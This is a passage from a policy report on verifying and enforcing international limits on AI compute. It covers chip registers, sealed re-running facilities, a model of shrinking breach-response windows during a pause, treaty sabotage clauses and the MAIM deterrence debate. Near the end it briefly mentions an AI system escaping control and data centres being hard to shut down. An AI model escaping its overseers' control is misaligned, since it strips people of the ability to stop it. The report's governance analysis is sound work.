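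The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records are less specific. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and many factories also draw large amounts of power day and night.

A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations but only three days to perform 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore do a lot to enforce a high cap, while a low one would depend almost entirely on the chip register. The two methods support each other because, if every new chip enters the register, inspectors need to search mainly for chips that a state failed to declare when it joined, and those chips gradually become obsolete.

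Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that most concentrate on monitoring declared chips and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. But better search methods may be hard to find, so they don't recommend putting all research effort into the search.

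### Confirming a claim without seeing the secrets

Inspectors who could read everything in a data centre would see model weights, training methods and perhaps military plans. States would refuse such access, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts, so inspectors need methods that let them check one fact while revealing little else.

In the re-running scheme, the developer could give inspectors hashes of the weights and data, from which nobody can reconstruct the files. When the inspectors choose a segment, the developer takes the files to a sealed facility that both governments have examined. The computers there repeat the segment, report only whether the results match, and erase the files. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whereas the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 200 gigabytes. If those answers are the only output, inspectors could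 not take a copy of the model.

Harack and colleagues recommend a facility of this kind, which they call a mutually verified data centre, together with simple monitoring hardware at the sites being checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a smaller prototype for companies that pay others to train their models. It records hashes during training and later repeats customer-selected parts of the training in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor designed to be unreadable even to the computer's owner. According to Ansari, these environments currently work on only one AI chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

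Cryptography may eventually remove the need to hand over any files. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct without showing the data. Such proofs are a mature idea and work well for small calculations, but *OVIG* reports that they are still too costly and difficult for routine use on large training runs.

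Inspectors can also protect secrets by asking narrower questions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests checking, for example, that the model running at a site is the one that passed an agreed test, or that training follows the agreed code and data. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds verification tools, but the advice is sensible because a narrow question needs less access, and governments can decide in advance whether they can tolerate the answer becoming known.

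Military sites are the hardest to check, because even a truthful report of how much computing an army does would help its rival. A treaty could require states to show only that a site stayed below the cap, and to keep AI chips away from other military equipment so that inspectors saw less of it. Inspectors would still need some access, because exempting military data centres would allow the programme that the other side fears most.

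### Who would build the equipment

A sealed facility or a guarantee processor is useful only if both sides trust it. The United States would suspect a device made in China of reporting false results, and China would suspect an American one of stealing secrets. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of a draft inspection scheme, argues that the design has to account for this distrust from the start.

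Publishing the chip designs would help, because each side's engineers could look for weaknesses in them. The engineers would then need to confirm that the finished chip matches the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of the devices and install the rest. If 10 of 100 devices had been altered, taking 20 apart would reveal at least one about 90% of the time, if the engineers could recognise the alteration.

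Another approach reduces the need to trust any one device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster so that it could be checked later. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor. The paper gives only a schematic design.

Joint development of verification methods could begin before there is a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could do research that both would trust. It groups the methods into three complementary approaches, labelled oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In this report's terms, site visits seem to fit the first label, re-running a training segment the second, and on-chip meters the third. The paper cautions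 that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, with officials and companies involved.

A joint paper by researchers shows that specialists from both countries can discuss inspection in shared terms, though it does not commit either government. The governments could now do the same through their official AI dialogue, which the American think tank IFP recommends using to prepare verification measures.

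### What is ready and what is missing

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI hardware:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, customs data, export controls |
| Near term | Chip register, location checks by signal delay, classification that withstands deception |
| Needs research and development | On-chip meters, proof of training, guarantee processors, built-in off-switches |
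| Speculative | Training runs that start only with every party's cryptographic approval |

The lower half contains most of the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most. Those in the upper half generally depend on a cooperative company or a government with authority over the site.

Inspectors with permission to enter a data centre could already count chips, install cameras, read records and question staff. They could also confirm that the data centre is switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the fallback when other checks leave doubt. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A freeze on new training would therefore be easier to check than a rule that allowed some training runs and forbade others, though the parties would give up more.

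More selective rules would take years to prepare. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip methods and another four years to put them into enough chips, a total of five and a half to eight years. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2 × 10²³ after five and a half years and about 2 × 10²² after eight. Meters introduced on that schedule would have to enforce a far lower cap than the one that seems sufficient now.

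The schedule could be shorter, because at recent growth rates, chips made over two years would provide about nine tenths of the world's AI compute. Scher and Thiergart also think one type of guarantee processor could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Making it secure against a hostile government could take longer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with a partial system and giving inspectors the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

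Harack and colleagues are more optimistic than Ansari. They assume that training can be spread over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even the secret work that armies and spy agencies do with AI. On these assumptions, they think states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already check an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. Their forecast depends on governments paying for the research and accepting equipment in their data centres, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to do so.

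Inspectors have no reliable way to test some claims. They may be able to establish how much compute trained a model, but not everything the model can do. MIRI hopes testing methods would catch up if an agreement slowed development. No one can prove that a large country contains no small undeclared site or unregistered copy of a model. AI in mobile weapons is almost as difficult to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification there even after five years of work, because no army wants a rival's inspectors examining the software that guides its drones and missiles.

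## What happens when a party breaks the limit

Detecting a breach helps only if other governments still have time to respond and an effective way to do so. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an agreed pause between two countries and finds that the time available to respond to a breach shrinks even while both comply.

### Why the response window shrinks

In the model, capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the leading country would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Each country's compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

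The other country, the follower, starts six months behind. It does its own research and also picks up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Its progress each month is

a + δG,

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. If the leader halts, the gap narrows and there is less left to copy, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If a stays constant, the follower catches up after

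T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Suppose diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. Then T = ln 4.9 / 0.132, or about 12 months, which is twice the original lag.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. In the full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, these two figures imply that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

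Suppose both countries pause. The capability gap stays the same, but companies keep installing chips. After two years each country has 16 times as much compute and therefore four times the research capacity. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74. Inspectors who compared the two countries' best models would see no change over those two years. An inspection system that took ten months to expose a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

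### The two conditions for an agreement

Gan then works out when both countries would rather comply than cheat or race. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breach in progress. Let C be a country's payoff when both pause, N its payoff when there is no agreement and both race, and B its payoff from a breakout that the rival fails to answer in time. In the example, C = 2.5, N = 1 and B = 3.2 for both countries.

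A country that cheats gets N if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, and B if it doesn't. The chance of escaping discovery throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(B − N)/(C − N)] / w.

With these payoffs, the logarithm is about 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires 0.0319 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. This rate gives a 32% chance of catching a breach in time, which is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

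Monitoring also has to be worth its price. If each unit of m costs a country k, the country will accept the agreement only if

m ≤ (C − N) / k.

Gan sets k at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 (about 0.0556) discoveries a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it |
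|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but doing so would reduce each country's payoff to 0.70, less than the 1 it would get from racing.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is worthwhile |
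|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which leaves both countries less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspectors. The model stops at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause because, after that, a cheating country could no longer catch up before the leader was due to restart.

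### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls these dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the numbers for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control.

Whether the agreement holds depends heavily on the assumed risks. In the main example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. In the underlying scenario, the risk is 80% in a race from the start and 2.3% after a 36-month joint pause. With those figures, a leader who discovered a breach early on would do better to keep waiting than to join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart would therefore not be believable, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but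 the agreement is then worthwhile only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts for about three days.

The deterrence condition is also too weak for a treaty on superintelligence. Under it, a government would lose on average by cheating, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% with a 12-month window would take 0.19 discoveries a month, about three and a half times as many as either country would pay for in the example. The price of monitoring also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

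Gan may overstate the problem by treating a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In the scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The window is therefore as short as Gan calculates only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself.

If compute keeps growing during a pause and nothing else changes, a later breakout will take less time than an earlier one. This general result doesn't depend on these numbers.

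### What a limit on chip production would do

If compute stopped growing, the window would no longer shrink during the pause. It would also be longer from the start. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial window from 12 months to 13.3, and stopping that growth would lengthen it further. The council's power to limit chip production therefore makes the MIRI draft better suited to a long pause than a treaty that only restricts training.

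Under Plan A, compute grows 100-fold between 2033 and 2040, which means it doubles about once a year, half as fast as in Gan's example. By a rough calculation, if everything else in the example held, the agreement would remain worthwhile for about three and a half years, which is shorter than the five years Plan A's pause is meant to last.

Plan A also narrows the hardware gap between the United States and China. That might persuade Beijing to sign, but it would leave Washington less time to respond if Beijing cheated. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it had the leader's compute, instead of 12. Publishing research methods, as Plan A requires, would probably shorten that time further. Gan finds that halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, more than twice as much as halving the growth of research capacity does.

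A production limit would not be enough by itself. Better algorithms would still shorten the window, so the limit would also need a research ban. Existing chips would also remain in place, and a government could expel the inspectors and start using those chips the same day. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would dismantle the chips and the factories. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose the milder version because it keeps the benefits of existing AI.

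### The responses in a treaty

The MIRI draft sets a fast timetable for disputes. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile search vehicles leaving the site. These steps could take less than two weeks, which is short compared with the windows in Gan's example. Finding the breach and deciding what to do about it would probably take much longer.

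If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the council can act only if the United States and China agree, so either of them could veto an inspection of its own site and any finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state cannot block an inspection on its own. The draft's procedure would work well against a small country that both powers wanted to restrain, but badly in a dispute between them.

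Either power could still respond by itself, most obviously by restarting its own programme, which needs nobody's permission and no access to the violator's territory. But that would end the treaty and bring back the race. Gan's grim scenario shows that the more a government fears superintelligence, the more it wants the treaty and the less anyone will believe its threat to resume racing.

Sanctions are less dangerous but generally slow. A state that expected to gain a decisive advantage within months might accept several years of lost trade. Denying it new chips would be more effective, because the world's compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. After a year without deliveries, a state that made no chips of its own would have less than a third of the compute it would have had if it had kept pace. But it could still use the chips it already owned, so denial works best against a project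 that needs far more chips than the violator has.

As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions." If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, any party may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy the hardware with military force. Except in emergencies, that party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish what it is attacking and when it will stop, keep the action proportionate, and not use it to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action.

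Scher and colleagues included this explicitly because they consider the threat of force essential to the treaty and think open rules would deter violators better and limit abuse. The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part. A great power whose data centres had been attacked would be unlikely to hold back just because it had signed such a clause, and countries outside the treaty would not have signed it. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

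The cited precedents for using force are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The results were mixed, since the 2025 strikes left the IAEA unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium was. An attack on a data centre might likewise stop one project but also end the inspections that would reveal later ones.

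### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals even if they never signed an agreement. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Their argument starts from the claim that sole possession of superintelligence might let a state dominate every other, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rival states could not accept either outcome. They could prevent both because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect, companies with poor security, and a fragile supply of chips. A rival that saw a dangerous project coming would therefore disrupt it, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with missile strikes. If every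 government knows this, none has much reason to start such a project.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely, because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between the great powers and denies that it is calling for attacks. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), agree that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the situation more stable by telling one another which projects they would attack, agreeing on the order of escalation, and building data centres far from cities.

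Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States leads. For the prediction to hold, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, which Delaney considers 70% likely. China must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the prediction holds. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but the list is useful because critics have attacked each step.

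### The objections and the replies

The most common objection is that nobody knows where the line is. AI improves by degrees, without an event as unmistakable as a missile launch. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks proposes drawing the red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI considers this far too late, since superintelligence might follow before anyone could react.

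Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down its power grid. This example is weaker than it seems, because a nationwide blackout would be obvious, while AI is taking over AI research gradually and may reach full automation without any visible event. The actual timing could fall between what the two sides expect. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress from automated coder to superhuman expert takes about three months.

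Other objections concern what rivals can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two kinds of error. American spies might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, and set off an attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm, as they apparently failed to foresee DeepSeek's success, and fail to act. The spying needed to watch a rival's laboratory also looks much like spying to steal its methods, so it could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

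*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a threat tied to a red line works only if states can already tell whether a rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply more persuasively that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a good reason to improve inspections, but it doesn't show that threats would be safe without them.

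Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model and rebuild damaged sites. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that projects may become harder to find and strike as developers spread out or protect their computers.

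If attacks only cause delay, a determined state may decide to put up with them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND similarly argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state preparing for sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This is plausible, and a delay could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate, but it doesn't show that rivals would give up the race.

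If a state is willing to accept delay, its rivals can deter it only by threatening something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which raises the danger of war. *Against racing to AGI* describes a similar problem if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack, because missiles would then be the only threat left. Wildeford and Delaney argue that states can also deter the threat of sabotage. They cite a 2018 American policy review that left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

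Hendrycks and Khoja regard pursuing superintelligence as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They may be right about who would be to blame, but both states could believe they were defending themselves and still end up at war.

MAIM also gives states a reason to leave their AI projects vulnerable. Delaney lists weaker computer security among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour, because it would let rivals monitor a project and stop it without missiles. It would also make it easier for criminals and spies to steal a dangerous model, and it would conflict with a treaty that requires developers to guard their weights.

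Some RAND analysts would rather reduce the fear that leads to threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want to make the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. A state that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to strike first. Resilience would help against a hostile rival, but it would also make data centres harder to shut down if an AI system escaped control.

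### Treaty enforcement and deterrence compared

| | Treaty enforcement | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What governments need to know | Whether a party has exceeded an agreed number of chips or operations | How close a rival is to superintelligence |
| Where the knowledge comes from | Declarations, inspections and intelligence | Mostly intelligence |
| When they must act | Within the response window, which may be about a year at first and shrinks as chips accumulate | Before a rival's project becomes decisive, possibly within weeks |
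| First responses | Questions, an inspection, then sanctions or a restart | Covert sabotage and cyberattacks |
| Main risks | A missed breach, a deadlocked council, a return to racing | A false alarm, or escalation between nuclear powers |

One large advantage of deterrence is that a rival doesn't have to agree to it. If R3 is right and rival states will never accept the same limits, threats may be the only option left. But S3 still applies. A government that cannot tell whether a rival is keeping a limit will find it even harder to tell whether the rival is about to build superintelligence, because the government has to judge a capability instead of counting chips.

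The two approaches overlap. The last enforcement step in the MIRI draft is authorised sabotage, which may be the only one left between its two founders because each can block the council. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards inspections and enforceable agreements. MIRI proposes fixing MAIM by drawing the red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where the treaty drafts also put their limits.

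An early red line gives governments time to check their suspicions. Under a treaty that caps training far below the dangerous level, a false alarm leads only to an embarrassing inspection. If governments instead wait until a rival seems weeks away from superintelligence, they may have to choose between attacking on doubtful evidence and doing nothing.
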